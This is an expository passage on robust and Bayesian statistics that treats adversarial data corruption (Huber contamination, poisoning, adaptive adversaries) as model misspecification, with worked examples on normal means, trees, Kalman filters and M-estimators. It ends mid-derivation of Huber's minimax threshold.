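# Adversarial Corruption as Model Misspecification in Robust and Bayesian Statistics

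## Statistical models, wrong models and an adversary

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, each labelled by the value of one or more parameters, that an analyst proposes as possible accounts of how some data arose. For example, a model of adult heights might be the family of all bell curves, with the average height and the spread as its parameters. Estimation uses the data to narrow down which members of the family are plausible. Most guarantees of statistical methods rely on the assumption that one member of the family produced the data. If none did, the model is misspecified.

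Misspecification is mostly an accident or a convenience. For example, people often choose a normal distribution because it is easy to work with, even though the data have fatter tails. But an adversary can also cause misspecification by altering some of the data to lead the analyst to a wrong conclusion. Robust statistics, which took shape in the 1960s, studies estimates that stay reliable when a small part of the data is bad, whatever the reason. Adversarial machine learning, a younger field, studies attacks on systems that learn from data. If the two fields face the same problem, analysts can use methods designed for honest mistakes against deliberate ones. If the problems are only similar, analysts need to know where they differ.

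### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics expresses uncertainty about a parameter θ as a probability distribution over its possible values. The analyst begins with a prior distribution π(θ), which encodes what she believes before seeing the data. The model supplies the likelihood p(x; θ): the probability it gives to the observed data x (a probability density, when the data are continuous measurements), taken as a function of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

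$$\pi(\theta \mid x) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(x;\theta)}{\int \pi(\theta')\,p(x;\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The result is the posterior distribution, and the denominator only rescales it so that the total probability is one. To predict a new case, the analyst averages the model's predictions over the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive distribution.

For example, an analyst has n = 100 measurements and models them as independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. Her prior is flat, so every value of θ has equal weight. The true θ is 0. The posterior is a normal distribution centred at the average of the data, with standard deviation 1/√n. If the 100 measurements are clean and average 0, the posterior is centred at 0 with standard deviation 0.1, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.20.

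Now suppose an adversary sets ten of the measurements to 10. The other ninety still average 0, so the average of all hundred is 1.0. The posterior mean moves to 1.0, but the posterior standard deviation stays at 0.1 because it depends only on how many measurements there are, not on how scattered they are. The 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 1.20, and the true value lies ten posterior standard deviations from its centre.

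The analyst cannot detect the corruption from the posterior, because a hundred uncorrupted measurements averaging 1 would have produced exactly the same one. The corruption is visible in the data, whose variance is about 10 while the model fixes it at 1, and a histogram would reveal this particular attack. Subtler attacks may be harder to detect.

### Correct and incorrect specification

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, gives the standard definition. A model is correctly specified if the data come from p(·; θ*) for some parameter value θ*, and misspecified if no value of θ gives the distribution of the data. Jewson declines to say whether the data or the model is at fault when the model is misspecified. He notes that people usually treat an outlier as a defect of the data, but it could just as well mean that the model lacks a component.

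The hundred measurements fit this definition. Before the attack, their source was a normal distribution with mean 0, which is a member of the family. Afterwards it resembles a mixture, nine parts normal around 0 and one part clustered around 10, and no normal distribution with variance 1 looks like that. (Mixtures of this kind have a formal theory of their own, Huber contamination.)

Data of the same shape can arise without an adversary. *Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) describes a well-known series of readings taken from rock during the drilling of a well. Within each layer, the readings are close to normally distributed, apart from outliers that the paper attributes to events such as tsunamis, earthquakes and eruptions. A standard Bayesian method for finding the boundaries between layers, run with a normal likelihood, marks some that don't exist.

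Statistical models are almost never literally correct, and priors almost never state the analyst's beliefs exactly. The influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but Jewson notes that collecting more data generally cannot alleviate a misspecified likelihood. According to Knoblauch and colleagues, the traditional remedy is to find out why the model fits badly, consult subject experts, and write a better model. This works for a careful scientific study with a handful of parameters, but they think it is hopeless for the very large models of machine learning, which nobody offers as a literal description of how the data arose.

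### What updating finds when every candidate is wrong

If no value of θ is correct, it isn't obvious what the posterior is a posterior about. The answer involves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. For a data source P₀ with density p₀ and a member of the model with density p_θ, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_0}\!\left[\log \frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]$$

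the expected log-ratio of the two densities on data from the source. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide.

It enters because the log-likelihood of independent data is a sum with one term per observation. By the law of large numbers, the average term settles on its expected value under the source. So for two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂ and a large sample,

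$$\log \frac{p(x;\theta_1)}{p(x;\theta_2)} \approx n\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_{\theta_2}) - \mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_{\theta_1})\right]$$

Of two parameter values, the one nearer to the source in KL divergence gains log-likelihood over the other at a steady average rate per observation, so the posterior odds in its favor grow exponentially. The amount by which the whole family misses the source is common to both values and cancels out. A posterior can therefore become extremely concentrated around a value that describes the data very poorly.

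The first general result is in Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. He showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that he called the asymptotic carrier. The carrier is the single true value when the model is correct, but it may contain several points when the model is wrong, and the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them. For example, if the analyst allows only θ = −1 and θ = 1 while the source has mean 0, both candidates are equally far off. The log-ratio between them then behaves like a random walk, and the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other for as long as data arrive.

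When the nearest point is unique, the posterior concentrates around that KL-nearest member of the model, provided that the divergence there is finite, the prior puts enough weight nearby, and the model isn't too complex in a technical sense. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved this in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which a prior that merely covers the neighbourhood of the nearest density is not enough. The requirements have since been relaxed for simple models. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, obtains the large-sample shape of the posterior without the usual smoothness assumptions, whether or not the model is correct. The result requires a log-concave prior and a log-likelihood that is concave in the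 parameter, as it is for a normal mean.

Suppose the source in the example is 90% normal around 0 and 10% normal around 10, both with variance 1. Its KL divergence from the model with mean θ is about 4.2 + (θ − 1)²/2 nats, which is smallest at θ = 1. The divergence is about 4.7 nats from the true model, with mean 0, and 4.2 from the model with mean 1. Both models describe the source very badly, but the wrong one fits better by half a nat per observation. Over 100 observations, the expected log-likelihood difference is 50 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, in favor of θ = 1.

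The 50 nats are the gain on the corrupted points minus the loss on the clean ones. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 makes the ninety clean points less probable by half a nat each on average, or 45 in all, and makes each of the ten points at 10 more probable by 9.5 nats, or 95 in all. The normal density falls off so fast that a value of 10 is close to impossible under either mean, but on a logarithmic scale the small increase in its probability outweighs the worse fit to the ordinary points. According to Jewson, Bayesian updating is generally sensitive to outliers because −log p grows without limit as p goes to zero.

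(The figures of 4.7 and 4.2 depend on spreading the corrupted tenth around 10. A source that put a lump of probability exactly at 10 would be infinitely far from every normal distribution, and the theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart would not apply. The gap of 50 nats in the sample holds either way.)

More data makes the analyst more certain of the wrong answer. With 10,000 measurements, a tenth of them again corrupted, the posterior is still centred at 1.0, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so the truth is now 100 standard deviations away.

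Misspecification doesn't always do this. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) take the same normal model with variance 1 and suppose the data come from a source with mean 0 and some other variance. The KL-nearest value is still θ = 0, so the posterior concentrates at the true mean, although its intervals may have the wrong width. Their earlier paper shows similarly that an analyst who assumes normal errors in a regression can still recover the regression function when the errors are not normal. So a wrong model harms the estimate when the departure from the model shifts the KL-nearest value. Such a departure may or may not occur naturally, but an adversary who wants to move the estimate will look for one.

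Much of the problem comes from using KL to measure nearness. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. The corrupted source in the example is 0.10 from the true model in total variation and about 0.42 from the model with mean 1, so the true model is much nearer. Classical robustness requires that conclusions change little when the source changes little in total variation, while the theory of posterior consistency uses KL, a much stricter notion of closeness. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) makes this mismatch central to its explanation of why robust Bayesian inference is hard. The paper also notes that a single corrupted observation can move the posterior arbitrarily far from the truth. In the example, setting one measurement to 100 moves the posterior as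 far as setting ten to 10, and setting one to 1,000 moves it to 10.

### Poisoning and evasion

The adversary in the example tampers with the data the analyst learns from. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this poisoning and places it in the training stage, where an attacker may insert or modify training examples and, in some settings, interfere with labels, model parameters or code. In evasion, the attacker instead changes an input to a model that is already trained and in use, usually by so little that the input still looks like the original. NIST's list of well-known cases includes stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs.

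Poisoning corrupts a Bayesian analyst's posterior, and with it every later prediction. Under evasion the posterior may be perfectly good, but the analyst evaluates the posterior predictive distribution at an input x′ when the label belongs to a different, unseen input x. The evidence has gone against the once plausible idea that averaging over a posterior would protect against evasion. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained a Bayesian neural network to recognise handwritten digits, then attacked it with small input changes computed step by step to increase its error. With a perturbation radius (the limit on how far the attacker may move an input) of r = 2, accuracy fell from 96% to 6%.

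### An adversary as a misspecified model

Arce and colleagues point out that an adversary who manipulates inputs breaks the assumption that all the data are independent draws from one distribution. They study evasion, where the model describes clean inputs but receives manipulated ones. Such a model is misspecified by the standard definition, and so is the normal model for the poisoned measurements. On this view, the posterior concentrates at the KL-nearest parameter whether an earthquake or an adversary produced the ten stray measurements.

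Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can respond to the analyst's choice of model. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) observe that Bayesian inference ordinarily assumes that data generation is benign, and that a strategic adversary can exploit its dependence on the likelihood. They study an attacker who knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, and uses this knowledge to choose how to alter the data.

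If an attack is a kind of misspecification, a defender can respond in two ways. The first is to trust the likelihood less, so that observations that are nearly impossible under the model have less effect. Jewson reviews methods of this kind, including coarsened posteriors, which condition on the data being close to the observed values rather than exactly equal to them. Another is the generalised variational inference of Knoblauch and colleagues, which lets the analyst replace the log-likelihood with another loss. These methods require no assumptions about who corrupted the data or why. Their drawback on clean data is that they discount genuine observations that happen to be surprising.

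The other response is to model the attack. Arce and colleagues add an adversarial channel, a probability distribution for the corrupted input given the clean one, and apply Bayes' rule to the enlarged model. In the running example, an analyst who knew the adversary's habits could replace her normal model with a mixture, 90% normal around θ and 10% normal around 10. Her model family would then contain the data distribution again, and updating would lead her to θ = 0. But if the adversary put the ten points at −10 instead, the enlarged model would be misspecified too, and its KL-nearest value of θ would be about −1, about as far from the truth as her original estimate.

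## When corrupted data and a wrong model are the same problem

The adversary could place ten measurements at 10, ten at −10, or make any of infinitely many other attacks, and a guarantee has to cover them all. Statisticians therefore first specify what the adversary may do. Usually they limit only the fraction of the data it controls. It can choose any values for at most a fraction ε of the data, called the contamination fraction, which is 0.1 in the running example. The standard versions of this limit differ in whether the adversary can also remove good data and whether it sees the data before acting.

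### Huber, total variation and adaptive contamination

In Huber contamination, which goes back to a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber, every observation is an independent draw from the mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P_\theta + \varepsilon\,Q$$

Here P_θ is a member of the model and Q is any distribution. The adversary chooses Q in advance and does not change the other observations. About ten of 100 measurements come from Q, give or take three.

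In total variation contamination, the adversary replaces P_θ with any distribution P′ within total variation distance ε of it, and the data are independent draws from P′. This includes every Huber mixture, since giving Q a weight of ε moves the distribution by at most ε. But this adversary can also choose where to remove probability from P_θ. For example, it could move the lowest tenth of the normal curve around 0 to the value 10. The measurements would then average about 1.18, compared with 1.0 if a Huber adversary placed a weight of one tenth at 10.

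In adaptive contamination, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and then replaces up to εn observations of their choice. With the hundred measurements, the adversary looks at all of them, picks ten and overwrites those.

The adversaries grow stronger in that order. A total variation adversary can copy any Huber adversary, and an adaptive adversary can copy any total variation adversary almost perfectly. The copy can fall short only because independent draws from P′ may happen to differ from the clean sample in more than εn places, and the adaptive adversary can change at most εn points. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) shows that the adaptive adversary must skip at most 5√n of the changes on average, a share of the sample that shrinks toward zero as n grows.

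### What the adversary gains by seeing the data

It is less obvious how much an adaptive adversary gains over an oblivious one, who must commit to a distribution before anyone draws the data. Blanc and Valiant's main result is that the gain nearly disappears if the analyst can collect more data. Take any method that uses n observations and works against an oblivious adversary. Collect a much larger sample of m observations, let the adaptive adversary corrupt it, and run the method on n observations picked at random from the m. Whatever yes-or-no test one applies to the output, the highest chance of a "yes" that the adversary can bring about differs by at most δ between the two settings, provided that m is of order

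$$\frac{n^4 (\ln k)^2}{\delta^4}$$

where k is the number of values an observation can end up with. If the adversary can only delete observations, k is 2 (keep or delete). For measurements on a continuous scale, the analyst first has to round them to finitely many values.

A toy case from the paper illustrates the proof. The data are tosses of a fair coin, and the adversary may change half of them. An adaptive adversary, who sees the tosses first, can turn them all into heads or all into tails, whichever takes fewer changes. No single distribution fixed in advance gives all heads half the time and all tails the other half. But an adversary who flips a coin before seeing the tosses to choose between "always heads" and "always tails" produces the same result. Blanc and Valiant prove that after random subsampling every adaptive attack looks approximately like a random choice among oblivious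 ones, at least one of which must do as much damage as the average.

For n = 100, the factor n⁴ alone is 100 million, so the theorem guarantees very little for a data set of ordinary size. Blanc and Valiant still advise practitioners who are unsure about their adversary to try subsampling.

Some extra data is unavoidable, because the adaptive adversary is stronger for certain tasks. In one of Blanc and Valiant's examples, the data are random draws from an unknown subset of m possible labels, and the analyst estimates the subset's size from the number of repeats. A sample of 5,000 contains about 12 repeats if the subset has a million labels and about 25 if it has half a million. An oblivious adversary who deletes 1% of the distribution hardly changes these counts, but an adaptive adversary who deletes 1% of the sample, or 50 observations, can remove every repeat. The analyst needs roughly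 √m observations against the oblivious adversary and roughly m against the adaptive one.

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a gap between adaptive and non-adaptive adversaries in a more familiar problem. Each observation has p normally distributed coordinates with variance 1, and the analyst must decide whether the vector of means is zero or at least a distance a from zero. When p is very large, this takes on the order of pε²/a⁴ observations against an adaptive adversary, but only pε³/a⁴ against one who fixes the bad points beforehand (ignoring logarithmic factors). At ε = 0.01 that is a hundredfold difference. However, the test that needs only the smaller number is too slow to compute in practice, and Canonne and colleagues give evidence that no fast test can work with so few observations.

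They raise the question partly because of poisoning: keeping the training data secret is a partial defence if an adversary who cannot see it is weaker. Secrecy helps somewhat when testing a mean, at least in theory. But estimating a mean to within a distance a takes a number of observations proportional to p/a² against either adversary, so an analyst estimating the mean of one quantity from a hundred measurements gains little by hiding them.

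### The coupling argument

So far, we have assumed that the model is correct and an adversary has corrupted the data. *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation* (Hopkins and Li, 2024) gives a short argument that extends these guarantees to the case where the data are uncorrupted but the model is wrong.

Suppose a method has a guarantee against an adaptive adversary. If the data are independent draws from any member P_θ of the model, and the adversary then corrupts a fraction ε of them, the method still returns a distribution close to P_θ. Now suppose the data are clean but come from a source P₀ outside the model, and some member P_θ lies within total variation distance τ < ε of P₀.

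The argument relies on a second meaning of total variation distance. If the distance between P_θ and P₀ is τ, we can generate pairs (X, Y) such that X has distribution P_θ, Y has distribution P₀, and X = Y with probability 1 − τ. To do this, we draw both density curves on the same axes. The area under both is 1 − τ. With probability 1 − τ, we pick a random point from this shared area and use its horizontal coordinate for both X and Y. Otherwise, we pick X from the area under only the first curve and Y from the area under only the second. Probabilists call such a joint construction a coupling.

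Suppose we draw n independent pairs this way. The X's are a clean sample from the model, the Y's are a sample from the real source, and the two samples differ in about τn places. An adversary who saw the X's could turn them into the Y's by overwriting the ones that differ. If there are at most εn of these, the adversary is allowed to do this, and the method's guarantee applies. The method uses only the Y's, which have the same distribution whether an adversary produced them or they came directly from P₀. So its output on uncorrupted data from P₀ is also close to P_θ, which is within τ of P₀.

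Suppose the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 1.2. The total variation distance between the two normal curves is about 0.088. With 10,000 measurements, the paired samples differ in about 880 places and almost never in more than 1,000, so a method that tolerates 10% corruption also tolerates this mistake. With only 100 measurements, the pairs differ in more than ten places about 26% of the time, and the guarantee then no longer applies. If the distance were 0.05, this would happen only about 1% of the time. Hopkins and Li leave a wide margin in their own illustration, with 1% corruption and a total variation distance of 0.001.

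The guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for the worst source at a given distance. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that an error in the standard deviation doesn't move the KL-nearest mean, so even the plain average would have been fine here.

When the observations are independent, the pairs can be built one at a time, so a small distance between two distributions for a single observation becomes a small number of differences between two samples. If the observations depend on one another, this step fails, and we have to work out directly how many places the two samples must differ in.

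The argument also proves only that a method that survives an adaptive adversary survives a slightly wrong model, not the converse. The converse holds by definition for the total variation adversary, which only chooses a source within ε of the model. For the adaptive adversary, the converse relies on Blanc and Valiant's theorem, which requires a much larger sample.

A "slightly wrong" model has to be close to the true distribution in total variation, which excludes some errors that look mild. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (Jacobs, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) argues that Huber's mixture is too rigid a description of wrong models because it leaves out the case where every data point has moved a little.

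### An error that no method can avoid

If a tenth of the data may be corrupt, the mean of a normal distribution cannot be determined exactly, even with unlimited data, because normal distributions with different means can become the same distribution after corruption.

Let p₀ be the normal density with mean 0 and variance 1, and p_μ the one with mean μ. Take the larger of the two at every point and scale it down:

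$$m(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\max\{p_0(x),\,p_\mu(x)\}$$

The area under the pointwise maximum of two densities is 1 plus their total variation distance. So m = (1−ε)max(p₀, p_μ) is a probability density when that distance equals ε/(1−ε), which is 1/9 for ε = 0.1. Subtracting (1−ε)p₀ from m leaves a nonnegative remainder with total weight ε, so m is a Huber mixture around the mean 0. By the same reasoning, it is also a Huber mixture around the mean μ.

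Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ apart have total variation distance 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If this distance is 1/9, then Φ(μ/2) = 5/9, so μ/2 is about 0.14 and μ is about 0.28.

Data from m therefore look the same whether the true mean is 0 or 0.28. Any estimator, given such data, behaves the same way in both cases, and whatever number it returns is at least 0.14 away from one of the two means. The general formula for this floor is Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))), which gives 0.013 when ε is 1% and 0.32 when it is 20%. (The sample median attains the floor in large samples.)

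The attack is hard to spot because, if the true mean is 0, the adversary's points all lie above 0.14 and most fall between 0.5 and 2.5, where genuine measurements are also common. You could see ten points at 10 in a histogram, but nothing looks odd here. The average of the contaminated data converges to 0.14, so against this particular attack the plain average does as well as any estimator could.

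The sampling error of the mean, 1/√n, shrinks as data accumulate, but the error floor from possible corruption stays at 0.14. Beyond about 50 measurements, possible corruption contributes more uncertainty than sampling does, and the standard posterior omits that uncertainty.

The error floor is higher for an adversary who can also remove data. Under total variation contamination, the adversary can move either distribution to the midpoint of the two, so two means are indistinguishable whenever their distributions are within 2ε in total variation. For ε = 0.1, means about 0.51 apart are indistinguishable, which gives a floor of about 0.25. The floor under adaptive contamination is at least as high when the sample is large.

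If an adversary produced m, one of the two means is the true one, but the analyst cannot tell which. If m is instead what nature produces, both normal models describe it equally well and no fact about the data makes either one true, so the analyst has to decide what "the mean" should refer to.

### Finding the root of a tree

With independent measurements, a small corrupted fraction ε causes a small error. Hopkins and Li study a problem with dependent observations in which an ε close to zero can make the inference fail completely. A fair coin determines the sign, +1 or −1, of the root of a tree. Every node above the bottom level has d children, and each child copies its parent's sign with probability (1+β)/2 and takes the opposite sign otherwise. (Hopkins and Li write ε for the bias β and ρ for the corrupted fraction.) After t levels there are dᵗ leaves. The analyst sees only the leaves'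 signs and wants the posterior for the root's sign. Problems of this kind arise in reconstructing evolutionary trees and in finding communities in networks.

Belief propagation computes this posterior exactly, working from the leaves upward. It gives each node a belief between −1 and 1, the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. If the children of a node have beliefs X₁, …, X_d, the belief at the node is

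$$\frac{\prod_i (1+\beta X_i) - \prod_i (1-\beta X_i)}{\prod_i (1+\beta X_i) + \prod_i (1-\beta X_i)}$$

For example, with β = 0.5 and three leaves +1, +1 and −1, the products are 1.125 and 0.375, the belief is 0.5, and the parent is +1 with probability 0.75. When dβ² is greater than 1, the Kesten–Stigum threshold, the leaves carry information about the root no matter how deep the tree is.

Suppose first that the adversary sees all the leaves and can flip any ε fraction of them. Hopkins and Li prove a result they believe was already folklore. If β is below some constant, the adversary needs to flip only a fraction that shrinks exponentially with the depth t to make a tree with root −1 look like one with root +1. Any method's advantage over guessing the root then also shrinks exponentially with t.

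The proof uses another coupling. We grow two trees, one from +1 and one from −1. A child is +1 with probability (1+β)/2 in the first tree and (1−β)/2 in the second, so we can pair the children such that each pair disagrees with probability β. We keep the trees identical below a pair that agrees and repeat the procedure below a pair that disagrees. A leaf differs between the trees only if every pair on the path down to it disagrees, which happens with probability βᵗ.

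When d = 50, β = 0.2 and t = 5, there are 312.5 million leaves, of which 100,000 (0.032%) differ on average. An adversary who may flip ten times that many can complete the swap with probability at least 0.9. The clean leaves are still informative, because dβ² = 2. The coupling argument would carry a method's guarantee against the adversary over to a wrong model, but by Hopkins and Li's theorem on adversaries, no method has such a guarantee here.

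### Corruption in random places

The attack on the tree depends on choosing the right leaves. Earlier work showed that if each leaf instead flips at random with a fixed probability below one half, the posterior at the root is still recoverable down to the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Hopkins and Li introduce an intermediate adversary, which they call semirandom. The adversary is allowed to change each leaf independently with probability ε. It sees every leaf and can then flip any of the permitted ones.

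Their main theorem is that ordinary belief propagation survives this. For any tolerance δ there is a constant C such that, if

$$d\beta^2 > C \log\frac{d}{1-\beta}$$

and ε is below some constant multiple of β, then on a deep enough tree the belief that the algorithm computes from the corrupted leaves is within δ of the true posterior, in average total variation distance. The proof uses ε = β/4. With β = 0.2, that means 5% of the leaves in random places, against a fraction of 1% for the adversary who picks the places. The tree with 312.5 million leaves falls outside this theorem, though. The proof needs a large C, and there dβ² is only 2 while the logarithm is about 4.1. Hopkins and Li leave open whether the result extends down to the threshold.

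The proof tracks how far the corruption moves the belief at each node. Directly above the leaves, a parent with sign +1 has children whose signs sum to about βd. The adversary may flip about βd/4 of them, and each flip lowers the sum by 2, so the sum stays at about βd/2 or more and the majority is still +1. The average shift in belief at least halves with each level further up. The adversary can coordinate flips in distant parts of the tree, which makes the proof harder. Hopkins and Li handle this by replacing the single adversary with many local ones, each of whom sees one subtree, and showing that these are not much weaker.

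The tolerance is close to the best possible. Once ε reaches 2β/(1+β), all the flips the coupling requires can fall on permitted leaves, and the root becomes unrecoverable again.

The corrupted leaves need not be chosen at random, as long as they are spread out. Hopkins and Li also allow the adversary c flips of their choice in every subtree of height k. If dβ² exceeds a multiple of log d, then for every c there is a k at which inference succeeds. In this case the analyst first adds noise by flipping each leaf at random with a small probability, then runs belief propagation. The noise limits how much any single leaf can change the posterior.

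Hopkins and Li restate these results as results about wrong models, and for this they need a new definition. Let μ be the analyst's model for a hidden variable X₀ and observations X₁, …, X_n, and let ν be the real distribution. Let 𝒢 be a collection of sets of observations. For one set G in the collection, μ and ν agree about the observations in G, and ν may do anything with the rest. The analyst knows 𝒢, but neither G nor ν. A method solves the 𝒢-misspecified inference problem with error δ if, for every G in 𝒢 and every such ν,

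$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}\; d_{TV}\big(\text{method}(x),\; \mu(X_0 \mid X_G = x_G)\big) \le \delta$$

where d_TV is total variation distance. In other words, the method has to do almost as well as someone who knows which observations the model describes wrongly and throws them away.

If 𝒢 contains every set with a fraction 1 − ε of the leaves, the problem is impossible, by the result on adversaries who choose which leaves to corrupt. But under the conditions of the main theorem, the problem is solvable for some collection of exponentially many sets, and a randomly chosen set of leaves works. So for a tree, one must specify where the model is wrong as well as how much of it is wrong. This question did not arise for the normal mean because the order of independent measurements carries no information. Hopkins and Li do not claim that their definition suits every problem.

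### Tracking a moving object

The same split appears in Kalman filtering, the standard way to track a moving object from noisy readings. The hidden state changes by a known linear rule plus random noise, and each reading is a linear function of the state plus more noise. If all the noise is normal, the Kalman filter gives the exact posterior mean. But a single bad reading can move its estimate by any amount.

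In *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) let the adversary control each reading with probability ε, so the times are random but the false values can be anything. Even clean readings never reveal the exact path, so, much like Hopkins and Li, they compare their algorithm with an ideal filter that knows which readings are false and ignores them. For any ε below one half, and for systems that meet standard stability and observability conditions, the algorithm's average loss exceeds the ideal filter's by an amount roughly proportional to ε log(1/ε). This excess grows only as log log T with the number of readings T.

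If the adversary picks the times, no such guarantee is possible. Chen and colleagues consider an object that moves in a random walk with steps of variance 1. Over the last 2εT of the T steps, the adversary invents a second walk that branches off from the real one, and replaces a random half of the readings with equally noisy readings of the invented position. The readings then follow two paths that are equally likely to be the real one. With 1,000 readings and ε = 0.1, the paths separate over the last 200 steps and typically end up 20 units apart, so any estimate of the final position is at least 10 units from one of them. Averaged over all T steps, the squared error grows in proportion to ε²T.

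Unlike belief propagation on the tree, the ordinary Kalman filter fails even when the corruption times are random, because a corrupted reading can be any number, while a corrupted leaf can only show the other sign. Discarding readings above a fixed size doesn't solve this. A random walk typically moves about √T from its start over T steps, so a cutoff high enough to keep the genuine readings also admits false ones of that size, which are enough to ruin the estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the filter with a more elaborate optimisation, which with high probability gives the same answer as the standard method when no reading is corrupt.

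## Robust estimators that limit the influence of each observation

When measurements are independent, as in the running example, an analyst can protect her estimate without identifying the false ones. She replaces the average with an estimator that no observation can move very far, however extreme its value. Statisticians have had good estimators of this kind for single quantities since the 1960s. Until 2016, the known methods for observations made up of many numbers were either inaccurate or too slow to compute.

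### M-estimators

The average of x₁, …, xₙ is the value of θ that minimises the sum of (xᵢ − θ)²/2. Up to a constant, this sum is the negative log-likelihood of the normal model with variance 1, which is why the posterior in the running example sits at the average. The median minimises the sum of |xᵢ − θ| instead. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, the reprint of a paper from 1964, looked for the best compromise between the two. He worked with what statisticians now call M-estimators (M for "maximum likelihood type"), which minimise

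$$\sum_{i=1}^n \rho(x_i - \theta)$$

for a loss function ρ that the analyst chooses. If ρ has derivative ψ, the estimate solves Σψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0. We can think of ψ as the force with which an observation pulls the estimate towards itself, and the estimate rests where the pulls cancel.

For the mean, ψ(u) = u, so the pull grows in proportion to the distance. For the median, ψ(u) is +1 or −1, so every point pulls equally hard and only the side it lies on matters. Huber's loss behaves like the mean near the centre and like the median further out:

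$$\rho_k(u) = \begin{cases} u^2/2 & |u| \le k \\ k|u| - k^2/2 & |u| > k \end{cases}$$

Its pull is u up to the threshold k and stays at k beyond it.

There are also losses for which the pull of a distant point returns to zero. A common one is Tukey's biweight,

$$\psi_c(u) = u\left(1 - \frac{u^2}{c^2}\right)^2 \ \text{for } |u| \le c, \qquad \psi_c(u) = 0 \ \text{for } |u| > c$$

With the customary c = 4.685, a point's pull on the estimate peaks at a distance of about 2.1, then falls to zero at 4.685 and stays there. The drawback is that the equation Σψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0 can have several solutions, since good points have no effect on an estimate placed in a distant cluster of bad ones. Analysts therefore start the computation from a safe value such as the median.

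### The influence function and the breakdown point

Loh (2021), in *A modern take on Huber regression*, gives the two standard measures of robustness. The influence function describes how the estimate responds to a tiny amount of contamination at a point x. If T(F) is the value of the estimator when the data have distribution F, and Δₓ puts all its probability at x, then

$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\Delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

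For an M-estimator on clean normal data with mean 0 and variance 1, the influence function at a point x is ψ(x) divided by the average of ψ′. For the mean it is x, which is unbounded. For the median it is 1.25 when x is positive and −1.25 when x is negative, however far x is from 0. The median's ψ has no useful derivative, but a direct calculation gives the size as 1/(2φ(0)), where φ is the standard normal density. Multiplying the influence function by the contamination fraction gives a first approximation to the shift in the estimate. If a tenth of the data is at 10, the mean moves by 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the median by roughly 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125.

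The breakdown point measures how much contamination an estimator tolerates before it becomes useless. For a sample X of size n, let Xᵐ stand for any sample that differs from X in m places. The breakdown point is

$$\varepsilon^* = \min\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{X^m} \left\|T(X^m) - T(X)\right\| = \infty\right\}$$

the smallest fraction of replaced points that can carry the estimate off to infinity. For the mean it is 1/n, because one point is enough. For the median it is one half, and no sensible estimator of a location does better, because beyond one half the bad points could pass for the good ones.

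The difference matters in ordinary data too. Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, a standard teaching example, include two values far below the rest. On the coded scale statisticians use, the average is 26.2, or 27.75 without those two. Changing the lowest value from −44 to −1000 would lower the average to 11.73. The 10% trimmed mean, which discards a tenth of the data at each end before averaging, would stay at 27.43.

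A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error is finite. If 40% of a large normal sample is corrupt, the median can be off by 0.97 standard deviations, and if 49% is corrupt, it can be off by more than 2 standard deviations.

### Huber's minimax estimator

Neither measure determines the threshold k. Huber derived it from a game between the analyst and an adversary who chooses the contaminating part of a Huber mixture around a normal distribution with mean θ. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's 1964 paper with the first general mathematical definition of an approximately valid parametric model.

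In the part of the theory that yields k, the contaminating distribution must be symmetric around θ. The adversary then cannot push the estimate to one side and can only make it noisier. In large samples an M-estimator has variance V/n, where

$$V = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\psi(X)^2]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi'(X)]\big)^2}$$

and X is an observation measured from θ. The adversary wants V to be large and the analyst wants it to be small. Huber found the pair of choices at which neither can improve. The adversary's best choice, the least favourable distribution, has density

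$$f_0(x) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \times \begin{cases} e^{-x^2/2} & |x| \le k \\ e^{k^2/2 - k|x|} & |x| > k \end{cases}$$

which is normal in the centre and exponential in the tails. The total probability has to be one, and this fixes k:

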